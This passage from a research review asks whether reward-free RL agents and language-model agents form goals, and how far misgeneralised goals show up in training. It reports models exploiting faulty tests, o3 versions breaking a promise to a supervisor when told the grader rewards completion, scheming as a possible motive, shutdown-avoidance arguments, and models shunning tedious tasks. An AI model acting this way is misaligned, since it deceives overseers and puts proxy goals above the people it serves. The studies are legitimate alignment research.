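|---|---|---|---|
| Single-goal agent | Not run | Partly run: new goals as input, and objects in new positions | Run in mazes, with changes to the representations; only observed in the robot arm |
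| DIAYN skill | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Entropy-seeker | Not run | Partly run: different energy limits, but no devaluation of food | Not run on the trained robot |

#### The single-goal agent

The prediction score would depend on when we measured it. The agent that went left at a fork 73% of the time did so because left looked more like the goal. If neither branch leads to the real goal, the agent scores 0 for reaching the goal and 0.11 nats for reaching the place that resembles it. After training has lowered the left branch's similarity to the goal, the agent almost always goes right, and its score for similarity rises to 0.68 nats, while its score for the real goal stays at 0. The score for the real goal could be high only once the agent's choices affected whether it got there.

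The arm succeeded with goals it was not given in training, which shows that its behaviour depends on the goal it receives, as its designers intended. Moving the bin while leaving the input unchanged would be more informative. The arm's goal would be a location if it carried the block to the bin's old position, and something closer to what a person means by "put the block in the bin" if it carried the block to the new one.

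The internal evidence is better for the maze agent than for the other two agents, because patching in the goal's vector made it move towards the goal.

#### One DIAYN skill

In the world with three rooms, a skill that always goes left would get the highest possible score, log 3 or about 1.10 nats, for seeking the left room. It would get the same score for avoiding the right room, because going left is the only safe choice when an agent that waits on the slippery middle floor may slide into the right room. Changing the rooms could distinguish the two goals, but only if the policy's inputs reflected the change. The mountain car's policy, for instance, receives only the car's position and speed, so it couldn't follow a hill that had moved.

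The skill was rewarded in training for being recognisable, but recognisability is not a goal of the finished policy. A devaluation test would show this. If the experimenter retrained the discriminator to associate the left room with a different code, the finished skill would still go left, because the policy doesn't use the discriminator when it acts.

A positive result would matter more here than for the robot arm. If a skill kept reaching the same outcome after an experimenter moved it, that would be good evidence that a goal had formed without anyone specifying it. If the skill instead repeated its old movements, it would be better described as a habit.

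#### The entropy-seeker

The occupancy agent shows how a high score can mislead. In the earlier example, it has three safe actions and one fatal one, and it almost never chooses the fatal one. The hypothesis that it wants to survive therefore gains log 4 − log 3, or about 0.29 nats, at each step, which is the highest survival score that any agent that avoids death can get in this world. But an agent that always took the same safe action would score just as high without seeking variety.

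In a related result, MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. An agent working towards something next week will therefore look at least as directed towards whatever it must achieve tomorrow to get there, so we can't tell from the score which outcome is the means and which is the end.

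Changing the outcome of a behaviour can show whether the system has a goal. In one calculation, an agent had five useless buttons to choose from once it was dead, and the fatal action became its most likely choice. This amounts to a devaluation test of survival. The agent stopped avoiding death once being dead offered more variety than being alive, so survival was a means to having options. It is unclear whether the same is true of the trained robot, because training could have produced a policy that simply keeps its body off the ground, whatever follows.

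### Are goals internal causes or useful descriptions?

People could agree about all these results and still disagree about whether the agents have goals. Abel and Ho treat goals as representations that control behaviour and can override habits. Such a goal combines with other goals and new information. For instance, runners who want to avoid injury will start to stretch once they learn that it helps. On this view, whether an agent has a goal depends on how it works.

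Rajcic and Søgaard think that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents. Several descriptions of an agent's goals may predict its behaviour equally well, and a score measures only how well a particular model fits. They also argue that if we follow Dennett and attribute goals because the description is useful, we can't also claim to have measured an objective property of the system.

They doubt that looking inside a system will help, because different systems may pursue the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify the task from a network's raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is good evidence against a signature shared by all networks with the same goal. It is weaker evidence against the approach of Bush and colleagues, who studied a single network while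 it was working and tested their interpretation by changing its memory.

They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. But this seems to be a question of which goal the mouse has, and testing whether it also searches for a yellow ball would help to answer it.

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* raises the more troubling possibility that we talk about goals when we don't understand how something works. People once explained the rain by the wishes of a god, and stopped when they had a better explanation. Something similar may be happening with the single-goal agent. Now that Bastankhah and colleagues can predict its exploration from similarity, saying it is "looking for the goal" adds less than it did. But explaining how an agent pursues a goal need not show that it has none. We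 completely understand the program that works out its tic-tac-toe moves from the rules, and "trying to win" still predicts what it will do when the rules change.

The disagreement matters most in untested situations, because we have reason to trust a useful description only in the kinds of situation where it has already predicted behaviour well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that understanding a network's internal workings might identify its goals in a way that holds up when circumstances change. Researchers who found an internal cause could also try altering it.

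The single-goal agent has the best claim to a goal in the causal sense, because researchers can replace the vector that represents its goal and it will go somewhere else. A person supplied that goal, however. A DIAYN skill also has an internal cause, since changing the skill code changes the behaviour, but the code selects a way of acting and doesn't obviously represent an outcome. The calculated entropy-seeker has no separate representation of survival that researchers could remove. Its tendency to stay alive is spread across the values of all its states, so "it wants to survive" is a useful description of that agent as long as death leaves it no choice of actions.

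## Does variety between training runs tell us how goals form?

The same training can produce different strategies, as when one robot arm flicks a block into a bin and another lifts it. These differences are poor evidence about whether the arms have different goals, because agents can pursue one goal by different methods and can also behave identically while pursuing different goals. Better evidence comes from tests that separate outcomes that occurred together during training. So far, researchers have run most of these tests on agents trained with rewards.

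### What five seeds can show

One hypothesis is that training determines the arm's goal, so every run produces an arm organised around getting the block into the bin. Another is that training leaves the goal open, so some runs produce arms organised around the bin and others produce arms organised around a particular point in space that happened to lie inside the bin throughout training.

An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable on that hypothesis. The ratio of the two probabilities, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how strongly. Suppose that training fixes the goal, and that each run is equally likely to settle on flicking, lifting or a mixture of the two. The chance that five runs do not all settle on the same method is

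1 − 3 × (1/3)⁵ = 0.988

Now suppose that training leaves the goal open and that the goal affects the method. Half the arms have the bin as their goal. They flick with a probability of 0.5, lift with 0.25 and mix with 0.25. The other half have the point in space as their goal, and they lift with a probability of 0.5, flick with 0.25 and mix with 0.25. Over all the arms, the probabilities come to 0.375 for flicking, 0.375 for lifting and 0.25 for mixing. The chance of seeing more than one method is then

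1 − (0.375⁵ + 0.375⁵ + 0.25⁵) = 0.984

The likelihood ratio is about 1.004. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would raise their probability of a fixed goal from 50% to 50.1%. Five identical runs would not have settled the question either, since that result has a probability of 0.012 under one hypothesis and 0.016 under the other.

These numbers are invented, but the difficulty doesn't depend on them. Seeing the methods alone tells us how common each one is, and very different assumptions about goals can produce the same mix. The variety does refute the hypothesis that the assigned goal and the algorithm together determine the method.

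### Variety that an objective demands

It also matters whether the objective requires variety or only allows it. DIAYN's objective requires it, because a run in which every code produced the same behaviour would have failed. Similarly, the entropy-seeking mouse circled its obstacle in both directions because always circling the same way would have lowered its entropy. In these cases variety is a sign that training worked, and it is no better evidence about goals than a high score would be.

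The arm's objective doesn't require different methods in different runs. Liu and colleagues give its actor a bonus for unpredictable actions, but an arm that always lifted the block could still earn that bonus by varying its small movements.

The objective also slightly favours methods that reach the goal early. With a discount factor of 0.99, an arm that delivers the block ten steps later and leaves it there gets about 10% less discounted occupancy of the goal state. If flicking the block is quicker than lifting it, the arms that lift have not learned the best policy, and some of the variety between seeds may come from incomplete training.

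### Agents that consistently learn the wrong goal

Training can also reliably produce the wrong goal. The result is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct.

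Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

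Success rates can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent can bump into a coin it is ignoring, and the trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent, trained with a method called ACE, kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward. It turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

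Langosco and colleagues found the same misgeneralisation with several random seeds. Every run had learned to do something that the reward was not meant to teach, so this consistency is not reassuring. This counts against treating variety between seeds as good evidence that training leaves goals open. Consistency shows that training favours some result, but not which description of that result is right. For example, the agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to show that "move right" explained the behaviour better.

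They also separated the goal from its stand-in, or *proxy*, in several mazes:

- **Cheese in a corner.** The agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Even when the cheese's position varied within a region around the corner during training, the agent relied on location until that region was quite large.
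- **Colour against shape.** The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line was in the way.
- **Keys and chests.** The agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent often collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the delay reduced its discounted reward.

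The agent's key collecting is especially relevant to goals that nobody chose. Keys had been useful only as a means to an end, but the agent kept collecting them even when it had more than it could use.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing likelihoods. Given an agent's path through a new situation, they compare two averages:

probability if the agent has a goal = Σ prior(R) × P(path | R), summed over reward functions R

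probability if it runs a fixed program = Σ prior(d) × P(path | d), summed over programs d

The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and the first average is typically larger. This test compares pursuit of a goal with a stronger alternative than random behaviour, but the result depends on the prior probabilities. The researchers calculated the averages explicitly only in a small grid world.

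Reward is not essential to this kind of failure. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten worked examples of simple sums, each with two unknown quantities that it had to ask about. It then asked at least one question even when nothing was unknown, such as "What's 6?" The examples left open whether the model should ask only when it needed to, and the model had received no reward for copying them. (It would be generous to call needless questions a goal, but the ambiguity is the same as in CoinRun.)

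### How often training must separate the goal from the proxy

Small changes to the training situations can matter far more than the seed. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, their agents generalised much better. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

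*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how rare these informative levels can be. It calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent can get the best possible score on the proxy goal and still score badly on the true goal. Suppose that 1% of levels are distinguishing and that scores run from 0 to 1. If an agent pursues the proxy on every level, its average score on the true goal is then at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore produce this agent.

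Abdel Sadek and colleagues' alternative minimises *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An adversary searches for the levels where regret is highest. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can train it on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, even if those levels were originally rare. The researchers prove that an agent within 0.01 of minimising its worst-case regret is also within 0.01 of the best score on any mixture of the available levels.

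The experiments used three kinds of maze. In one, cheese usually lay in a corner, and in another, it usually lay on a dish. The third had 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%. Standard training produced misgeneralisation in the corner and chest mazes until that share reached about 10%, but in the dish maze 1% was enough to prevent it. In the corner maze, every regret-based method prevented misgeneralisation at 1%, and some did so at lower shares.

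The most flexible adversary succeeded at every positive share tested, but only when the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level. When it had to estimate that score in the chest mazes, it did worse than standard training. It also can't amplify distinguishing levels unless they already exist in training or its edits can produce them.

The robot arm's five runs resemble that last case. They all had the same goal state, so their assigned task didn't distinguish "block in the bin" from "block at these coordinates". More seeds would have produced more ways of moving the block without distinguishing these two goals.

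### How earlier goals affect later ones

Training history may reveal more about goals than seeds do. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, some with a single target and others with two in succession. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.1 at every other step.

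The researchers first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second target, which added another 96. They tested all 108 agents on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The objects included colours and shapes that the agents had never seen.

Nothing in training required consistent choices between two objects, but the agents made them. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted its choices by

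probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one more than C, the agent should choose A over B about 73% of the time and A over C about 88%. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This is good evidence of stable preferences, though a simple attraction to certain shapes could also produce them.

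Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the most influence of any feature, and black had the least. Langosco and colleagues' agent had shown the opposite tendency when it chose the yellow gem. The results differed even though both experiments used image-based mazes and the same standard algorithm, so neither is good evidence that networks generally prefer colour or shape.

Features of the first target also remained attractive after training on the second. When the two targets shared a feature, that feature became more attractive and the new feature gained less. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a value and adding up the values of a target's features. In their model, training raises the target's total to a fixed level.

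A simplified version shows why the order matters. Suppose the level is 2 and every feature starts at 0. Training on a red cross gives red 1 and cross 1. Training next on a black cross starts from a total of 1, because the agent already values crosses. Training splits the missing 1 equally, so cross rises to 1.5 and black to 0.5. Red stays at 1, since no red object appeared in the second stage. The agent now values the red cross at 2.5 and the black cross at 2, so it should prefer its old target to the one it was just trained to reach.

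The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others, and lets training on one feature change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including 190 whose mazes contained a distracting object. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the preferences of those with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect overall.

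Each agent had only one seed, so the experiment can't show how often identical training produces different preferences. But it does show how to find out, by measuring what agents choose when two possible targets are in different places. If the researchers had recorded only routes to the training target, they would have missed the lasting attraction to red.

### Does the training signal become the target?

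Suppose a robot receives a reward whenever it clears away a cup. One view is that it will learn to want the reward and treat cups as a means of getting it. Another is that reward shapes the robot without becoming its goal. In many standard algorithms, the size of the reward affects how strongly an update reinforces the computations that produced an action. If those computations concern cups and tables, the update will strengthen them. Training can't strengthen reward-seeking computations in a robot that never represents reward, because it has none.

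To compare these views, an experiment has to separate reward from the task by offering one without the other. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert that did so. They then replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new expert even though it could observe that it was receiving negative reward. This fits the shaping view better, although the agent may not have learned how to use that observation.

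The shaping view is less certain for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They do exploit faulty tests, but that doesn't settle whether reward is their goal, because a model that writes the expected answers into its code may only be trying to pass the test.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to separate these motives in partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 that had not yet had safety training. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded completing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then put both copies in a situation where finishing the task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor.

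Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, which is strong evidence that beliefs about reward can come to control behaviour. But Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it wants the grader's approval only to protect another objective, so the result doesn't establish that reward was its final goal.

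What an agent can see may also affect which goals it forms. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained policies on simulated money tasks that displayed the policies' payoff. These policies learned to pursue the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, and they followed the display when the researchers changed it. Policies that had never seen the display kept to the real task. The shaping view can accommodate this result, since training can attach a preference to a visible number.

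Reward-free agents have no reward to pursue, so they can't show whether agents come to pursue reward, but they can show whether agents come to pursue their training objective. Recognisability, for example, shaped the DIAYN skills without becoming their target. Suppose an agent could consult its discriminator and sought out situations that made the discriminator guess confidently, even after those situations had stopped leading to the agent's usual behaviour. That would count against a general version of the shaping view. Showing that a reward-free agent has a goal would confirm only that goals don't require a reward signal, which is compatible with both views.

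### Selection by behaviour

The shaping view explains what reward does to an agent, but not which goals will result. Another account, *behavioural selection*, predicts that a computation gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. This resembles natural selection, with patterns of computation in place of organisms.

The CoinRun agent would have succeeded in training if its goal were "reach the coin", "go right" or "get reward". It would also have succeeded by planning to behave well until training ended and then do something else, which researchers call *scheming*, if it were capable of making such a plan. Selection can't distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour, so a prediction of the agent's motive must also depend on which motives the network represents most easily, what it learned earlier, and which behaviours it happened to try.

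According to later clarifications of the account, the differences between these motives could become important when circumstances change after training, and the account leaves out both reflection, through which a capable system might revise its own motives, and the spread of ideas between systems. Both omissions could matter a great deal for advanced systems, though neither process helps explain a maze agent.

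Behavioural selection describes the coloured-shape results fairly well. The first stage selected for an attraction to red, and the second did nothing to remove it. But it would have been hard to predict that shape would influence the agents more than colour. The account can also fit any behaviour if a motive can be as narrow as "turn left in this cell", much as an observer can invent a reward function to fit any policy. It becomes testable when researchers state the possible motives before they run the test.

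The account applies easily to reward-free training, because whatever raises the training objective can take the place of reward, as surprise did for the curious agents that avoided dying. A behaviour that persistently lowered the training objective would be harder to explain if the agent was still learning and had often tried something better. A behaviour that didn't lower the objective wouldn't be a counterexample, nor would one that the agent had never found a way to improve. The flick and the lift don't test the account, because both move the block.

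### Counting the goals that fit

Some researchers have tried to predict an agent's goals by counting the possible ones. Many goals would lead a capable agent to do well in training, including any long-term goal that gives it a reason to co-operate for now. The designers intended only a few of these. If training is roughly equally likely to produce any of them, the agent will likely end up with an unintended goal. Krakovna and Kramar's nine-to-one argument about avoiding shutdown also depends on treating the goals that fit the training as equally likely.

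Critics reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. If a network has to label 100 pictures as cats or dogs and learns the correct labels of 20, there are 2⁸⁰ ways to label the rest, or about 10²⁴, and only one is entirely correct. Yet trained networks often label new pictures well. Training does not pick at random from all the rules that fit, so counting those rules is little help in predicting which one it will produce. The count also depends on how people divide up the possibilities, because "wants the coin" can be counted as one goal or a thousand.

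Defenders of counting respond that these critics should have counted a network's possible internal settings instead of the rules it could learn. The settings determine the network's behaviour, and many different settings can produce the same behaviour. In a tiny network described by ten bits, a rule that needs three bits leaves seven free, so 2⁷, or 128, settings produce it. A rule that needs eight bits leaves two free, so only 4 settings produce it. If one of these simple rules and twenty of the complicated ones fit the training data, 128 settings produce the simple rule and only 80 produce any of the complicated ones.

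This answers the comparison with memorising well, but it makes the original argument much harder to complete. Nobody knows how many parameter settings of a large network correspond to each goal, or whether training favours goals in proportion to that number. Some defenders say they never meant a plain count and were arguing that unintended goals are simpler. That claim needs its own evidence, and a goal that is simple to state in English may not be simple for a neural network.

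The CoinRun results fit neither side's argument well. If ten goals fit the training and were equally likely, the chance that five independent runs would all learn the same one would be 10 × (1/10)⁵, or 1 in 10,000. Langosco and colleagues' agents consistently learned the same proxy, so treating the goals as equally likely is a poor model of what happened. But the critics' point that networks generalise offers little reassurance, because these agents coped well with levels they had never seen and used that ability to run past the coin.

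The critics also doubt that a network contains a separate goal for training to select. They think it may contain many habits and responses, which people later summarise as a goal. Defenders point out that people seem able to redirect a wide range of abilities towards a new aim, which suggests that something like a separate goal is possible. The single-goal agent has a separate goal only because its designers built an input for one and chose what to put in it. The agent shows that a network can work this way, but not that training would create this arrangement on its own or fill it with an unintended goal.

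A reward-free experiment could help by recording how often each goal arises, instead of counting the possible goals. If many runs of the same training produced agents with widely varying goals, it would become more plausible that each possible goal is equally likely for that kind of agent. If nearly all the runs produced the same goal, that assumption would look as poor as it does in CoinRun. Either result would require measuring the goals themselves.

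### An experiment with forty seeds

The four-legged robot from the proposed devaluation test would suit this experiment too, because its objective doesn't mention food. Researchers could give it a camera and a compass, then make food coincide with a particular place:

1. Train 40 robots with different seeds in arenas of various shapes. The food is always a red ball in the north corner.
2. Switch off learning, and check that each hungry robot can still reach the north corner when obstacles block its usual route.
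3. Put each hungry robot in 20 new arenas with the ball in a different corner. Record whether it goes first to the ball or to the north corner.

The obstacles help to separate a robot that has lost its abilities from one that is using them to reach the wrong place. Suppose that a robot with a settled preference follows it 90% of the time. The four hypotheses then predict different results:

| What training does | Visits to the ball in 20 tests |
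|---|---|
| Fixes the goal on the food | About 18 for nearly every robot |
| Fixes the goal on the corner | About 2 for nearly every robot |
| Leaves the goal to the seed | About 18 for some robots and 2 for others |
| Produces no settled preference | About 10 for every robot |

With one test per robot, the last two hypotheses could give the same result, since half the robots might go each way under either one. Twenty tests per robot can distinguish them. A robot that chooses at random has only about a 1.2% chance of going to the same place at least 16 times, while a robot with a settled preference has about a 96% chance of going to its preferred place that often.

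The number of seeds also matters. If one run in ten produces a robot that prefers the corner, five runs will produce no such robot 59% of the time, while 40 runs will produce none only 1.5% of the time. But even five robots would be more informative than the five arms were. If training is equally likely to produce either goal, all five robots will prefer the ball in only one of 32 experiments on average. If training fixes the goal on the food, all five will nearly always prefer the ball. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 32, compared with 1.004 for the flick and the lift.

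Researchers could then move the food in 1% or 10% of the training arenas, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with their cheese, and see when the preference for the corner disappears. Training a second set of 40 robots with an ordinary reward for eating would show whether the absence of reward affects which goals form. Researchers could also record how each robot moves. If the robots that jump usually prefer the ball and those that walk usually prefer the corner, a robot's way of moving would be some evidence of its goal.

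## How far do the findings carry over to language-model agents?

The findings about reward-free agents carry over only in part. A language model learns from text in which people pursue goals, so it can behave purposefully by imitating those people, whereas the robot arm had nobody to imitate. Developers also train language models further with rewards, and users write prompts describing what sort of agent the model should be. A language-model agent's behaviour could therefore come from a goal, a habit, imitation or the prompt, and most studies so far leave more than one of these explanations open.

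### Comparing the stages of training

In pretraining, a language model learns to give a high probability to each *token* (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next in its text. Training raises

log (probability of the true next token)

averaged over all the text. The robot arm's critic raises a very similar quantity, the log of the probability it gives to the true future among several candidates. Both networks learn by prediction, and neither objective ranks outcomes as better or worse.

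However, the arm produces its own training data. As its critic changes, the arm moves differently, and the new movements become new data. The exploration seems to depend on this loop, since the single-goal algorithm learned less reliably from experience that other exploration methods had collected. In pretraining, the text is fixed before training starts, so there is no counterpart to the best-understood mechanism in the reward-free experiments, an implicit reward that fades as the agent visits a place.

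The text also shows people pursuing goals, as in chess records, letters of complaint and accounts of expeditions. A model that continues such text well has to produce the same kinds of steps towards an outcome.

After pretraining, developers usually train the model on examples of good responses and then with rewards. The table compares each stage with the simulated agents.

| Stage | What training raises | Closest case among simulated agents | Main difference |
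|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Probability of the text that follows | The critic's matching exercise | The text is fixed, and people wrote most of it |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Probability of a demonstrated response | None of the reward-free agents | The reward-free agents had no demonstrations |
| Training with rewards | A score from a reward model or an automatic check | The CoinRun and maze agents | The language model starts with human concepts and many abilities |
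| Use with a prompt | Usually nothing | The arm's goal input, or a skill code | A prompt can describe a task, a character and a situation in words |

The last row is the closest match. A prompt selects one of many behaviours that a single network can produce, much as a skill code does. But a language-model agent can also write its own prompt. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) contrasts curiosity-driven learning, which rewards individual actions, with language-model agents, which can put a whole task into words and then attempt it. People can read such a goal, unlike a vector of 64 numbers, but the goal an agent writes down may not control its behaviour.

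### Leanings that outlast pretraining

Training with rewards does not start from a blank slate. In the standard idealised version, it changes the model's probabilities as follows:

probability after training = probability before × exp(β × reward) ÷ a constant

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose a pretrained model is eight times as likely to answer "love" as "freedom", and β is 1. If "freedom" earns one point more than "love", training cuts the ratio from 8 to about 2.9. The two answers become equally likely only if "freedom" earns log 8, or about 2.08, points more. Pretraining gives some answers a head start that the reward has to overcome.

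The reward itself can carry a similar bias. Developers often score responses with a *reward model* instead of a human judge. A reward model is a language model trained further on pairs of responses that people have compared. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and others on Meta's Llama models. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

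The Gemma-based models tended to rank words about relationships higher than the Llama-based models did, while the Llama-based models tended to rank words about individual achievement and freedom higher. On average, five of the ten top-scoring tokens for the Gemma group concerned relationships and none concerned achievement. For the Llama group, an average of 3.67 concerned relationships and 2.33 concerned achievement. The contrast reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing ever, so the rankings depended on the question.

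Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the pretrained versions of two small Gemma and Llama models. They then trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The gap between the families was widest at the start and narrowed only during about the first third of training. Bringing the families close together took roughly 100,000 or more comparisons. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, though their training method is designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

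These leanings are not goals, because a reward model takes no actions. It ranks "love" above "freedom" but does not pursue love. The most likely explanation for the leanings is imitation of different bodies of text, although the experiments don't identify which text. The leanings could still influence the goals of other systems, because developers use reward models to train assistants. Similarly, Brown and Young's maze agents were still attracted to features of their first target after training on a second.

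*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports deliberately producing a related effect. Changing the text about AI in pretraining improved models' scores on tests of *alignment*, meaning how closely they behave as their developers intend, and the benefit lasted through later training. It remains to be tested whether this also makes a model less likely to acquire an unintended goal early in later training and then protect it.

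### Agents left without a task

Language-model agents with no assigned task seem comparable to curiosity-driven agents. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six commercial models a memory store and a way to message a human operator, then ran each model three times, for ten cycles each. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent took on a project. One agent designed a search algorithm inspired by ants and wrote code for it that it couldn't run. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself, such as by trying to predict its own next action. In the other seven, it philosophized about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 took on projects in every run, while Claude Opus 4.1 philosophized in every run.

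The prompt gave these agents no task, but it described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore. The software also restarted an agent whenever it finished a response, so none of them could stop. The operator also had some influence. When a Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to observe "what emerges" when an agent has freedom, and the agent then picked emergence as its first topic. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible source of the behaviour. The consistency between runs is less impressive because the models ran at settings that allow little randomness.

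In a larger experiment, reported in *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found much less activity. They gave ten models, most of them small or older, folders of invented public-service records, such as city budget proposals. The open-ended prompts included "Do what you want." and each run lasted up to 50 turns. The agent read the records in 96.9% of the 1,800 open-ended runs, but it produced a file or set itself a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3%, it wrote nothing and continued until it ran out of turns or time. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, 86.0% of agents produced something, though only half read the records first.

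Both experiments used Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's, it spent all three runs on philosophy and experiments on itself. In Kozachek and Srivastava's, it produced something in 32.2% of open-ended runs, and typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped. The experiments differed in more than their prompts, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. But because the same model behaved so differently, it is hard to attribute the philosophy to a drive that the model has in every situation.

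The idle runs don't show that the agents lacked goals, either. The agents couldn't ask anyone questions, and in 32.4% of open-ended runs they wrote that they needed an instruction. We would expect a system trained as an assistant to wait for instructions. A curiosity-driven agent in a video game doesn't have this habit because nobody gave it instructions during training.

### Twelve weeks on the open internet

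*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious deployment and the hardest to interpret. It gave six agents internet access, long-term memory and a budget, and counted running out of money as death. Over about twelve weeks, the agents wrote essays, built websites and composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and one sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5.

At first the agents mostly replied to people and to one another, but later most of their messages were spontaneous. In the original prompt, the researchers told each agent that it was a personal assistant with no independent goals and that it should not pursue self-preservation. In late April they deleted those instructions and described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world", and spontaneous activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the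 effect of this change from behaviour that would have emerged anyway.

The definition of "spontaneous" was also loose. It covered any message that an agent sent when nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. A timer woke the agents regularly, so a message written because the timer went off would count as spontaneous.

The OpenLife agents saved money, waited and changed their plans when funds were low, which looks like the entropy-seeking agents' search for food. But the entropy-seeking agents avoided death because their objective scored death below being alive. The OpenLife agents had a prompt about living and a budget, and their models had learned from text by people who understood running out of money. Imitation and the prompt could account for the saving without any survival goal from training.

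None of the agents earned enough to keep running after a starting balance of $600 ran out, so the researchers began paying them $15 a day. Masumori and colleagues observed that a model good at solving assigned problems was much weaker at finding and solving problems that would help it persist. This is some evidence against a strong survival goal, although many websites also blocked the agents by requiring a phone number or a test to prove they were human. A fairer test would run the same model with both prompts at once, keeping the budget and timer the same.

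The six agents' self-directed writing also became more distinct over time. The agents ran on several different models, though two pairs each shared a model. The robot arm's early experience changes its network, but these agents' networks stay fixed, and their differences build up in notes that they write and later reread.

Without such notes, copies of a model may hardly differ. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models and human participants choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most models either exploited a single solution or performed surprisingly badly, with little variation between copies of the same model.

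### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

An agent with stable goals should make consistent choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that a utility function could summarise language models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and that these choices became more coherent as models became more capable. This is a stronger finding than showing that some utility function exists, since an observer can always invent one for a single fixed policy. But the models only stated their preferences and faced no consequences.

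In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks, such as converting 40 temperatures or 80, and then carry out the one they chose. The models tended to pick the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks of the same length, and this difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, the researchers asked models to write whatever they liked, then wrote questions that would prompt similar text. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to questions that real people had asked.

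Sam Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, because developers have no obvious reason to train a model to avoid tedious work. A serious alternative explanation is that the models imitate people, who often complain about such work. A habit of producing familiar text could also explain the leisure result, because the models chose questions whose answers resembled text they already tended to write. The researchers had no access to the pretrained versions of the models, so they could not check when any of the preferences arose.

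They also found that more capable models made fewer circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For everyday questions, the correlation between capability and circular choices was −0.67. It weakened to −0.60 when they left out models that strongly tended to pick an option because of its position. For professional tasks, leaving those models out weakened the correlation to −0.25, which chance could easily explain.

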